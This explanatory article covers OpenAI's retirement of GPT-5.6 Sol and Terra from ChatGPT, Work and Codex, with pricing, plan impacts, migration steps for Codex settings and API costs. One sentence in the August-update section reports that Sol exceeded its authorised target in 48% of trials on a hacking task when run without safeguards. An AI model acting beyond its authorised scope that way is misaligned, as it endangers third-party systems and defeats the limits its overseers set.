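# OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT

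## GPT-5.6 and the models that followed it

GPT-5.6 is a family of three large language models that OpenAI released to the public on 9 July 2026. From largest to smallest, they are Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol was OpenAI's flagship model until September and stayed available in ChatGPT after newer models arrived. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI will withdraw Sol and Terra from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, on 23 December 2026.

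### Models, products and names

A model is a trained neural network that takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and produces text. ChatGPT is a product OpenAI built around its models. It stores conversations, adds the company's standing instructions to each request and gives the model tools such as web search. When OpenAI swaps the model inside ChatGPT, the screen may look the same while the answers change in tone, length and accuracy. One model can also behave differently in different products. OpenAI cautions in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch post for a later model, that the post's test results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's output because the instructions and tools differ.

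People use OpenAI's models in four places:

- **Chat** is the part of ChatGPT for ordinary conversation.
- **Work** carries out longer office tasks. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* described an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and files and turns it into documents, spreadsheets or presentations. By late August it could also act on some websites that require a login; the examples in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* include filling out passport renewal forms and checking the cost of an X-ray through an insurer's portal.
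- **Codex** writes and changes software. Programmers run it from the command line or in the desktop app, which has combined Chat, Work and Codex since July, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.
- **The API** is the paid interface through which developers call a model from their own software. The program names the model it wants, for example `gpt-5.6-sol`, and the developer pays by the token, a word or piece of a word.

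OpenAI introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna with GPT-5.6. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number gives a model's generation and the name gives its tier, and that each tier can advance at its own pace. Some generations therefore lack a tier. For instance, there is a GPT-6.1 Terra but no GPT-6.1 Luna.

OpenAI meant Sol for the hardest work, such as programming, research and cybersecurity. Terra was for everyday work, with performance close to that of the older GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna was the fast, cheap option. The launch prices per million tokens show the distance between them:

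| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 |

OpenAI later cut Sol's price to $4 and $20. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, guarantees this promotional price until at least 21 November. With GPT-6, the company added a tier above Sol called Astra.

The model menu in Chat does not list Terra or Luna, and its entry for GPT-6 has no tier name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who picks "GPT-6" gets GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the highest one.

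Those settings are the thinking levels, which control how much a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Chat has five: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Subscribers to Plus, the standard plan for individuals, can use levels up to High. The more expensive Pro plan includes all five, as do the Business and Enterprise plans for organisations. People on Free and on Go, the low-cost plan, have a single Think button instead. The API has a separate scale for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs from "none" to "max".

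The amount of reasoning at a given thinking level varies between models and can change within one. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* in February 2026 that it tunes each model independently and that thinking times are not directly comparable across models. Comparing GPT-5.6 at High with GPT-6 at High therefore doesn't hold the amount of reasoning constant. The same entry says that on 10 January OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings and unintentionally lowered a third, Extended, which it restored on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than before from a model with the same name.

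### Preview and general release

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. Only a small group of partners, whose identities the US government knew, could use the models, through the API and Codex. The government had asked for this staged start. OpenAI agreed to it as a short-term step but objected to making it standard practice, saying it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cybersecurity defenders.

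Cybersecurity took up much of the announcement. OpenAI called Sol its most capable model yet for security work and said it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

General release followed thirteen days later, on 9 July. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after its exchanges with the administration. The worldwide rollout to ChatGPT, Codex and the API took about 24 hours, according to Notebookcheck (2026). In ChatGPT, OpenAI made Sol available only on the higher paid plans, not to Free, Go or logged-out users.

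OpenAI's main claim at launch was about Sol's score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks across 55 fields. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, quoted OpenAI's figures, which put Sol at 53.6%, 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In a new table that OpenAI published in September, Sol still had 53.6% but Fable 5 had 48.7%, which narrowed the gap to 4.9 points. The later table uses each model's best score at any effort setting, which may explain the change.

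Altman also said that Sol was 54% more token-efficient at agentic coding tasks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI said Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while using about a third of the output tokens.

Early testers liked the model, though not all ranked it first. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, called Sol world-leading at operating a computer. The investor Matt Shumer found Fable "quite a bit better" on almost every task. Dan Shipper, head of the media company Every, recommended GPT-5.6 for everyday work and Fable for more ambitious tasks. According to Axios, testers respected Fable for its raw intelligence and GPT-5.6 for its reliability on regular tasks.

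### The August update

On 6 August OpenAI changed which model the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to in Chat. Until then, ChatGPT had switched between separate models for quick replies and for longer reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a new version of Sol that would do both for Plus and Pro subscribers, so that raising the thinking level would no longer feel like switching to a model with a different tone. Users now set the level with a slider.

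OpenAI had tuned this version for conversation, intending it to give more focused answers with less formatting and to correct users when agreeing would not help them. Its example was a question about cycling across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant, the older model for quick replies, produced a bulleted forecast with many caveats. The new Sol's answer was that the rider would probably stay dry and that the headwind was the bigger problem, and it suggested a light jacket.

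OpenAI also aimed to improve accuracy. In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with the new Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. These figures support the claim that Chat's quick answers improved. OpenAI reported no comparison between the new Sol and the Sol of July, so it is unclear whether the new version was more accurate.

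Free and Go users got Luna as their default model that week, and unlimited text chats and the Think button the week after. The Decoder described this as a trade-off in which users got more chats but a weaker model. It also doubted that the slider would be useful, since users had largely ignored earlier ways of switching between models. Luna is weaker than Sol, but in OpenAI's own test it made far fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant.

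The update's most lasting effect was that two models now shared one name. OpenAI confined the conversational Sol to Chat and left the version in Work and Codex unchanged. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* also reported this limit. OpenAI confirmed the division in a footnote to its September launch post for GPT-6 Astra, where it states that its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the version in the API, Codex and Work, and that the one in Chat is "slightly different". The footnote does not give the size of the difference.

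Praise for one version therefore does not carry over to the other, and neither do test results, good or bad. The testers whom Axios quoted in July had used Sol before the conversational version existed, and Browne's praise was for operating a computer, which has little to do with conversation. The 68% reduction in answers with factual errors applies only to Chat's version. In OpenAI's tests of the version in the API, Codex and Work, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of trials on a difficult hacking task when run without its normal safeguards. A subscriber who likes how Sol writes in Chat and then calls `gpt-5.6-sol` through the API will get the version that OpenAI did not tune for conversation.

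### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2

GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's strongest model on 3 September, less than two months after GPT-5.6's general release. It went first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users. Its lead over Sol varied by test. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 57.9% against Sol's 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line. On BrowseComp, which tests web search, the scores were 91.5% and 90.4%, and on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis they were 61.2 and 60.9. On this evidence, Astra offered a good deal of improvement to programmers with long tasks but little to people who used Sol mainly to look things up.

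Smaller and cheaper GPT-6 models came next. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna entered the API on 22 September, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases and withdrawals and accepts corrections from the public. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. In *Versionsinformation*, the Swedish edition of its release notes, OpenAI says the model performs nearly as well as Astra on complex work. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's launch price. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October in Work, Codex and the API. OpenAI says in *ملاحظات الإصدار*, the Arabic edition of the notes, that Terra is not available in Chat.

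Chat received new models later than the other products. The announcement on OpenAI's developer forum that GPT-6 was rolling out in ChatGPT is dated 7 October, eight days after GPT-6.1 Sol began to reach Work and Codex. Its title refers to "all ChatGPT users", but OpenAI's help page limits GPT-6 in Chat to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, while Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna.

GPT-6.2 repeated the pattern. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reported that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol into Work, Codex and the API on the same day, with Astra for the most demanding projects and Sol as the cheaper choice for everyday coding and writing. The tracker lists both releases on 17 November. That fits IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布 GPT-6.2 Sol 登陆 ChatGPT*, a Chinese news report that says the Chat rollout began on 23 November, less than a week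 after the launch in Work and Codex.

The GPT-6.2 Sol in Chat is again a separate version for everyday conversation. The models in Work and Codex did not change with it, according to *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026), from the Hong Kong site unwire.hk. The site also notes that Artificial Analysis tested the API version of GPT-6.2 Sol. The confusion that began with GPT-5.6 in August therefore continues with its successor, and a fair comparison of the two models has to use either the Chat version of both or the API version of both.

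| Date in 2026 | Model | Where it became available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Work, Codex and the API; Sol also in Chat | OpenAI, Axios |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, conversational version | Chat | OpenAI |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Work, Codex and the API; in Chat at the Pro thinking level. Limited access at first | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | API; Chat from 7 October | endoflife.date, OpenAI |
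| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Work, Codex and the API | OpenAI |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Work, Codex and the API | OpenAI |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Work, Codex and the API | endoflife.date, Webtekno |
| 23 November | GPT-6.2 Sol, conversational version | Chat | IT之家 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept its own entry in Chat's model menu throughout. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved people who had chosen "Latest" to the new model and kept those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol on that model. OpenAI said on its help page at the time that the GPT-6 rollout did not retire older models. Subscribers who disliked GPT-6 could stay with GPT-5.6, and some were still doing so in late November.

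## What OpenAI announced and which users it affects

OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 on Monday 23 November 2026, in a post from its ChatGPT account on X. TechRadar reported that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 Sol from Chat, Work and Codex on 23 December, and GPT-5.6 Terra from Work and Codex the same day. OpenAI added that it generally retires models two generations back, which frees computing capacity for newer ones.

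Users therefore have 30 days' notice. The report on the Chinese site ITHome (IT之家) is dated 24 November because of the time difference. Subscribers who received GPT-6.2 Sol in Chat on the day of the announcement have a month to compare it with GPT-5.6. Others will have less time because the rollout is gradual, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026).

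### What "deprecated" means

TechRadar reports that OpenAI will "deprecate" Sol in Chat and remove Sol and Terra from Work and Codex. OpenAI uses the word "deprecated" in two ways, so a software developer could take this to mean that Sol will remain available in Chat for a while.

OpenAI's developer documents sort API models into three states. An active model has no announced retirement, while a deprecated model has one but keeps working until its shutdown date. After shutdown, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. For example, OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December, so the model is deprecated but usable for those six months.

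The announcement probably did not use "deprecated" in this sense, which would make 23 December the start of a notice period and let subscribers keep choosing GPT-5.6 Sol afterwards. OpenAI's stated purpose is to free computing capacity, and a notice period would free none. OpenAI has also used "deprecated" before to mean outright removal from ChatGPT. In its January notice about several older models, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had first deprecated GPT-4o and later restored access, so the deprecation must have removed access. In September, OpenAI applied the word to the separate intelligence levels in ChatGPT Voice when it replaced them with the controls from text chat.

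The announcement must therefore mean removal. Under the developer definition, GPT-5.6 Sol has been deprecated in ChatGPT since 23 November, and its shutdown date there is 23 December.

### Which plans lose which models

How the retirement affects users depends on their plan and the product they use. The table covers only GPT-5.6 models and is based on OpenAI's help page as of about 19 November. The entries for Sol Pro, the highest GPT-5.6 setting in Chat, are inferred, as explained below.

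| Plan | Chat | Work | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Has Luna; loses nothing | No GPT-5.6 model listed | Has Terra; loses it |
| Go | Has Luna; loses nothing | No GPT-5.6 model listed | Has Terra; loses it |
| Plus | Has Sol up to High; loses it | Has Sol, Terra and Luna; keeps only Luna | Has Sol, Terra and Luna; keeps only Luna |
| Pro | Has Sol and Sol Pro; loses Sol and almost certainly Sol Pro | Has Sol, Terra and Luna; keeps only Luna | Has Sol, Terra and Luna; keeps only Luna |
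| Business | Has Sol and Sol Pro; loses Sol and almost certainly Sol Pro | Has Sol, Terra and Luna; keeps only Luna | Has Sol, Terra and Luna; keeps only Luna |
| Enterprise | As Business, where administrators allow it | As Business, where administrators allow it | As Business, where administrators allow it |

People who only chat on Free or Go lose nothing, because they have no access to Sol. OpenAI's pages conflict on which model they have. The help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna, but in the release notes for 7 October, OpenAI wrote that Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna from the next day. Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, also reported a rollout to every plan. The help page is more recent, but OpenAI may not have revised all of it. In mid-November it still described GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming" the default, a change that dates from August. The conflict doesn't matter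 for the December retirement, because OpenAI is withdrawing neither version of Luna.

Free and Go users who program with Codex will notice a change, because Terra is the only GPT-5.6 model that OpenAI lists for them there. They should keep Codex itself, which comes with every plan according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, but it is unclear which model they will get. GPT-6.1 Terra would be the natural successor, but OpenAI released it only to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and education plans. OpenAI could extend it to everyone or move Free and Go users to Luna, a smaller class of model than they have now.

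It is also unclear whether Free and Go users still have Terra in Work. OpenAI's July launch details, reproduced by 9to5Mac, gave them Terra in both Work and Codex. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, rolls out GPT-5.6 model family* also reported that the desktop app offered Work on every plan. But OpenAI excluded Free and Go users when it brought Work to the web and mobile apps. These accounts are compatible if Free and Go users could open Work only on the desktop. Any who still have Terra in Work will lose it on 23 December.

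Paying users lose more models but have clearer alternatives. In Chat, OpenAI is giving GPT-6.2 Sol to the same four plans that will lose GPT-5.6 Sol. In Work and Codex, subscribers can already choose among several newer models. Organisations that pay by credits can switch to GPT-6 in Chat without paying more per message, since OpenAI's early November rate card listed it and GPT-5.6 Sol at 10 credits each. In Work and Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

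A model can be off by default in an Enterprise workspace, and members cannot use it until an administrator turns it on. An employee could therefore lose GPT-5.6 Sol in December before getting GPT-6.2 Sol, if the administrator has not turned on the newer model by then.

In the announcement, OpenAI also didn't specify whether the change in Codex will apply to everyone. Programmers can sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account or use their own API key. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August, only people who signed in with ChatGPT lost access. If it does the same in December, people who use their own keys would not be affected. OpenAI told those who lost GPT-5.4 in August to replace it with GPT-5.6 Terra, so anyone who switched that day will have to switch again after 114 days.

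### Sol Pro and the automatic switch to GPT-5.6

OpenAI did not mention GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, its model for difficult tasks and long-running work, in the announcement. According to the help page, the only way to use it on the $200 Pro plan is to choose GPT-5.6 Sol in the model menu and set the thinking level to Pro. This will no longer work once Sol leaves the menu. OpenAI could add another way to use Sol Pro, but it has not announced a plan to.

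Subscribers to the $200 plan stand to lose the most. GPT-6 Pro, the highest setting of the newer model, has a weekly limit. Subscribers who reach it can currently switch to Sol Pro, which has its own daily allowance, subject to a combined daily limit. Unless OpenAI raises the GPT-6 Pro limit, subscribers to this plan will have fewer Pro-level messages after 23 December.

On the $100 plan, both Pro models share one weekly allowance, so users who lose Sol Pro have one fewer model to choose from but can send the same number of Pro messages. Business plans also share the allowance between the two models, and Business Premium users get 50 Pro messages a week in total.

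Some $200 subscribers also use GPT-5.6 without choosing it, because ChatGPT switches them to "GPT-5.6 Thinking" at Medium when they reach the GPT-6 Pro limit. OpenAI's label almost certainly refers to Sol, the only GPT-5.6 model available in ordinary chats on paid plans. OpenAI will need a different fallback by 23 December, and GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 at Medium would be an obvious choice. The help page, which dates from about 19 November, before the announcement, still describes the switch to GPT-5.6 as a current feature.

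### Products the announcement leaves out

GPT-5.6 also runs in several products that OpenAI did not name on 23 November:

- **ChatGPT for Excel, PowerPoint and Word.** OpenAI's early-November rate card for Business and Enterprise customers gives GPT-5.6 Sol as the default in these add-ins, where it is available. The other choices are GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra.
- **Workspace Agents.** These are agents that organisations set up inside ChatGPT. The only model on their rate list is "GPT-5.6", at the same price as Sol.
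- **Daybreak Blue.** This is a service for approved cybersecurity customers. It runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and costs the same.
- **ChatGPT Voice.** Since September, Voice has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions. It uses the same model controls as text chat, so it will probably lose Sol when Chat does.

The omission matters for the office add-ins, for example. If OpenAI withdrew Sol and Terra from them without adding another model, customers would have only Luna, the weakest of the four models, and Astra, which costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol. OpenAI will presumably add a newer model or keep Sol in the add-ins for longer. It is harder to tell whether the announcement covers Daybreak Blue, because OpenAI lists it among the rates for Work and Codex, which the announcement does cover, but controls access to it through a separate approval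 programme.

### What OpenAI had said about older models

Until 23 November, OpenAI's help page gave no sign that the company was about to retire GPT-5.6 Sol. "The GPT-6 rollout does not retire older selectable models," OpenAI wrote there. That sentence was on the page by about 10 October, a few days after GPT-6 reached Chat, and remained in the mid-November version and the update of about 19 November. In an answer further down the page, OpenAI repeated that "this rollout" was not retiring older models.

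OpenAI promised in that sentence that the arrival of GPT-6 would not itself remove other models from the menu, and it kept that promise. By 23 December, GPT-5.6 Sol will have remained available in Chat for 77 days since the GPT-6 rollout began. But OpenAI did not promise a minimum period or commit to keeping older models when it released the next one, and it announced the retirement alongside the later GPT-6.2.

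The announcement therefore does not contradict the help page, though subscribers had some reason to be surprised. The page described GPT-5.6 Sol as a separate option that "remains" in the menu, and it included no end date or rule about models two generations back. In the update of about 19 November, OpenAI also wrote that regular Chat would keep its existing model choices after GPT-6.2 launched in Work and Codex. Four days later, OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Sol to Chat and said it would retire GPT-5.6 Sol in a month.

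### Errors in press reports

ITHome and KultureGeek's *GPT-6.2 devient disponible dans ChatGPT après Work et Codex* (2026) correctly reported that Sol would leave Chat, Work and Codex and that Terra would leave only Work and Codex. Some other reports described a broader retirement than OpenAI had announced.

TechRadar's report that GPT-6.2 would fully replace GPT-5.6 in late December is nearly accurate for Sol in Chat, but not for Terra, which has no GPT-6.2 version, or Luna, which OpenAI is not retiring. If the help page is right about Free and Go, a GPT-5.6 model will still answer those users' chats after 23 December.

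The announcement does not cover the API, so Infobae (2026) was too broad in reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol would no longer be usable in OpenAI's services. In mid-November, GPT-5.6 was not on OpenAI's list of API models due for shutdown, and OpenAI normally gives developers at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. Infobae also reported that paying subscribers would keep access for some additional weeks. Those weeks are the notice period, which ends on 23 December, and OpenAI has offered no extension.

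## What happens to chats, settings and software that use GPT-5.6

Existing GPT-5.6 chats will probably continue with a newer model, and their owners won't have to do anything. Codex settings and automated jobs that name GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra may fail on 23 December or switch to another model unnoticed, so they need more attention. Software can keep calling GPT-5.6 through the API for now.

### Existing chats, projects and custom GPTs

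Answers written by GPT-5.6 Sol should stay in their chats after OpenAI removes the model, because ChatGPT stores the text. Another model will then continue those chats, since ChatGPT sends the current model the earlier conversation with each new message. The new model will also handle requests to redo old answers, so anyone who wants another attempt from Sol should ask for it before 23 December.

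OpenAI did not say in the announcement which model will take over, but when it removed GPT-5.1 in March, it said existing conversations would continue automatically on "the corresponding current model". It matched the models by role, moving chats with GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant, those with GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and those with GPT-5.1 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro.

Projects, which group related chats and files, also moved to other models. Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own standing instructions, moved automatically from a retired model to its closest equivalent, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The guidance for GPT-5.5, which left ChatGPT on 14 October, was less specific. Business Today reported that users would have to switch to other models and that OpenAI had suggested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra for Codex.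 The report did not cover what would happen to open chats.

If OpenAI follows the March pattern, GPT-5.6 Sol chats will move to GPT-6.2 Sol at the same thinking level. This is an inference, supported by the October rollout of GPT-6, when OpenAI moved people who had chosen "Latest" to the new model "at the same effort". Mondo's *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model* reports that "Latest" now leads to GPT-6.2, at levels from Instant to Extra High. Chats will more likely move to GPT-6 where GPT-6.2 has not arrived by 23 December or an administrator has left it off.

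It is less clear which model takes over GPT-5.6 Sol Pro chats, because Mondo's list of levels for GPT-6.2 does not include Pro. The nearest equivalent is GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra and has tighter limits on some plans.

OpenAI let Business, Enterprise and education customers keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks after removing it from ordinary chats. It made no exception for GPT-5.1 and has not announced one for GPT-5.6.

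On 26 October, OpenAI stopped allowing new custom GPTs in some Enterprise workspaces, and it is moving the existing ones there to a newer format. The original of each custom GPT becomes read-only after the move, so staff who want to adapt its instructions to a new model should do so beforehand.

GPT-6's answers in Chat may also look different because a new feature, Intelligent UI, can add visuals and interactive elements. People who prefer plain text can turn off "Layout and visuals" in ChatGPT's settings on the web, although OpenAI says some visual elements may still appear.

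### Codex and Work settings

Chat users pick a model from a menu, but in Codex the model is often set in a file written months ago. When OpenAI withdrew earlier models from Codex, users reported two different results.

A programmer using Codex inside Xcode, Apple's programming application, reported an error on Apple's developer forum (*关于在Xcode26.3上使用codeX*). Codex would not run `gpt-5.2-codex` for someone signed in with a ChatGPT account. Someone replied that OpenAI had recently removed the model for people who sign in that way. The programmer could either pick a newer model in Xcode's Intelligence settings or update Xcode.

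In the other case, Codex silently substituted a different model. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Codex Refuses to use gpt-5.1-codex-mini on SSH connections?*, had named gpt-5.1-codex-mini in a settings file and found Codex using GPT-5.3 Codex instead. Another user replied that OpenAI had retired the small model the day before. These are single reports, and they don't establish which result a given program will produce in December. Substitution may be worse for unattended work, because people notice when a job stops, but a job running on a different model can use up a plan's allowance faster or change its output for weeks before anyone looks.

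#### Why the sign-in method matters

Codex is a program on the user's computer, and how the user signs in determines how they get a model and pay for it. With a ChatGPT account, Codex uses the subscription's allowance, and OpenAI decides which models the subscription includes. With an API key, Codex sends ordinary API requests, and the user pays for each token. OpenAI has not explained why it treats the two differently, but the API has its own rules about advance notice, and OpenAI would break them if it withdrew a model from API key users at the same time as from ChatGPT users.

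OpenAI has made this distinction at least three times this year:

- In April it removed six older models from Codex for people who signed in with ChatGPT. Developers could keep using them with their own key, according to The Tech Outlook.
- In August it removed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the same terms.
- In October it removed GPT-5.5 for what Business Today called "plan-based authentication" and kept it in the API.

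A programmer who needs GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra in Codex after 23 December can probably switch to an API key. Codex and the API use the same version of Sol, so switching would change only the bill.

Each member of a team has to make that switch separately. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains that settings in a shared project file cannot override a user's own choice of provider or sign-in.

#### Where the model name may be

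According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex reads settings from several places, each overriding the ones before it: the user's own file (`~/.codex/config.toml`), optional profile files for particular kinds of task, the project's folder, and the command line. Changing only the user file may therefore have no effect. If that file names `gpt-6.1-sol` but the project file still names `gpt-5.6-sol`, Codex will request GPT-5.6.

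Before the August removal, OpenAI told customers to update workspace defaults, saved model settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Vaughan (2026), in *The GPT-5.6 Migration Playbook*, added the scripts that test and build software automatically. He suggested searching the usual folders for the old name. Adapted for December, his command is:

`grep -r "gpt-5.6" ~/.codex/ .codex/ .github/`

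Only some of the command's matches need changing. `gpt-5.6-luna` can stay, because OpenAI is not withdrawing Luna. The bare name `gpt-5.6` needs changing, since it points to Sol in the API. Matches in profiles stored inside the main settings file may have no effect, because Codex stopped reading those profiles in version 0.134.0 and GPT-5.6 requires version 0.144.0 or later. The command won't find scheduled jobs or company-wide defaults stored elsewhere.

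The natural replacement for GPT-5.6 Terra is `gpt-6.1-terra`, on plans that include it. It does not suit organisations that require OpenAI to run the model in the United Arab Emirates, because OpenAI does not support that option for it. The candidates to replace GPT-5.6 Sol are GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anyone who followed OpenAI's October advice to move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol will have to move again after 70 days.

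In Work, people who choose GPT-5.6 by name should select another model and check any scheduled tasks. Those who use the default presets, which set a model and a thinking level together, may not need to change anything. By late October, those presets included GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

Making these changes before the last week is safer. In April, OpenAI hid the old models from the Codex menu seven days before removing them. It has not announced that it will do the same for GPT-5.6, but if it did, Sol and Terra would disappear from the menu on 16 December.

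### The API schedule

OpenAI retires API models on a separate schedule from ChatGPT. It emails customers who are actively using a model and adds the model to a public list that gives the date of the notice, the shutdown date and a recommended replacement.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, and at least three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or for Codex. Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. After a shutdown, some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running.

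No GPT-5.6 model was on the list in mid-November. On 26 November, three days after the ChatGPT announcement, endoflife.date still listed Sol, Terra and Luna as active. If OpenAI gave notice on 6 December and kept to its six-month minimum, the earliest shutdown date would be 6 June 2027.

A model can remain in the API long after it leaves ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but didn't announce its API shutdown until 1 October. The shutdown is set for 1 April 2027, so developers will have had the model for almost 13 months longer than ChatGPT subscribers. GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT in October and was still active in the API in late November.

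OpenAI has not always kept to the six-month minimum. On 14 October it gave notice that it would shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months later, although neither is a preview or a specialised variant. OpenAI's list does not include a reason for the shorter notice. Developers who depend on GPT-5.6 should therefore be able to switch within three months, even if they plan for six.

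In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* directed users of GPT-5 to `gpt-5.6-sol`. By November it recommended `gpt-6.1-sol` instead, and its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any GPT-5.6 model as a recommended replacement. Developers who followed the August advice don't have to move yet, but GPT-5.6 is a poor choice for a new project that has to last.

Software can check for a planned shutdown automatically through OpenAI's API, which can return a list of models. A model's entry may include a `shutdown_date` field. Checking it daily would catch a shutdown even if the email notice went to a former employee's address.

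### What GPT-5.6 Sol costs through the API

A subscriber who wants to keep Sol after 23 December could pay for it by the token. Suppose this person sends 600 messages a month, about 20 a day. For each message, the model reads 4,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and produces 1,000, including its reasoning. That comes to 2.4 million input tokens and 0.6 million output tokens a month.

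At the promotional price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the input costs $9.60 and the output costs $12, for a total of $21.60. OpenAI guaranteed that price only until 21 November, so the table also includes the cost at the launch price.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 600 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4 | $20 | $21.60 |
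| GPT-5.6 Sol, launch price | $5 | $30 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | $12 | $12.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $10.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $43.20 |

The Terra prices apply OpenAI's 20% cut of 30 July to both input and output. The GPT-6.2 prices are calculated from those of earlier models. Webtekno reported that GPT-6.2 Sol kept the GPT-6.1 rate of $2 for input and $10 for output, and that GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, which launched at $10 and $50. At these prices, GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least twice as much as GPT-6.2 Sol for the same number of tokens.

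The total depends heavily on how people use the model. At a high reasoning setting, Sol might produce 5,000 tokens per message instead of 1,000, which would raise the promotional-price bill from $21.60 to $69.60. Long conversations also cost more because the model processes the earlier text again with each message. With 40,000 input tokens per message, the original example would cost $108 a month.

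Caching reduces that cost. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for text it has recently processed and still holds, but 25% extra to store new text. If 36,000 of the 40,000 tokens came from the cache each time, the bill would fall from $108 to about $33. Web searches and some other tools cost extra, and the API's free tier does not include Sol.

Even at the same price, the API would not give subscribers the Sol they know, because OpenAI limited the conversational version to Chat. It has offered developers chat variants of some earlier models, such as `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`, but not of this one.

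The API also lacks ChatGPT features such as saved memories, projects and past conversations. Developers can connect Sol to web search, file search and a tool for running code, but they have to turn each one on and write or find an app to chat in. Paying for the API may therefore disappoint someone who mainly likes the tone of Sol's answers in Chat. It makes more sense for programmers, who already use the API's version of Sol in Codex.

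### How to test a replacement before 23 December

OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. Chat users can make the same comparison, but after 23 December they won't be able to get new answers from GPT-5.6. Developers can repeat the test for as long as GPT-5.6 stays in the API.

The first step is to collect 20 or 30 real prompts from past work, each with an answer that proved good. Invented prompts tend to be too easy. The set should include ordinary requests and a few that went wrong before, such as instructions with many conditions or requests for documents with a fixed layout.

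The next step is to run every prompt on both models in the product that will be used afterwards. GPT-6.2 Sol's score of 57 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, reported by unwire.hk, is for the API version, so it can't replace a test of the version in Chat. Each prompt needs a new chat, with the same files and personal settings for both models. Otherwise one model may have helpful context that the other lacks. It also helps to run important prompts two or three times, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

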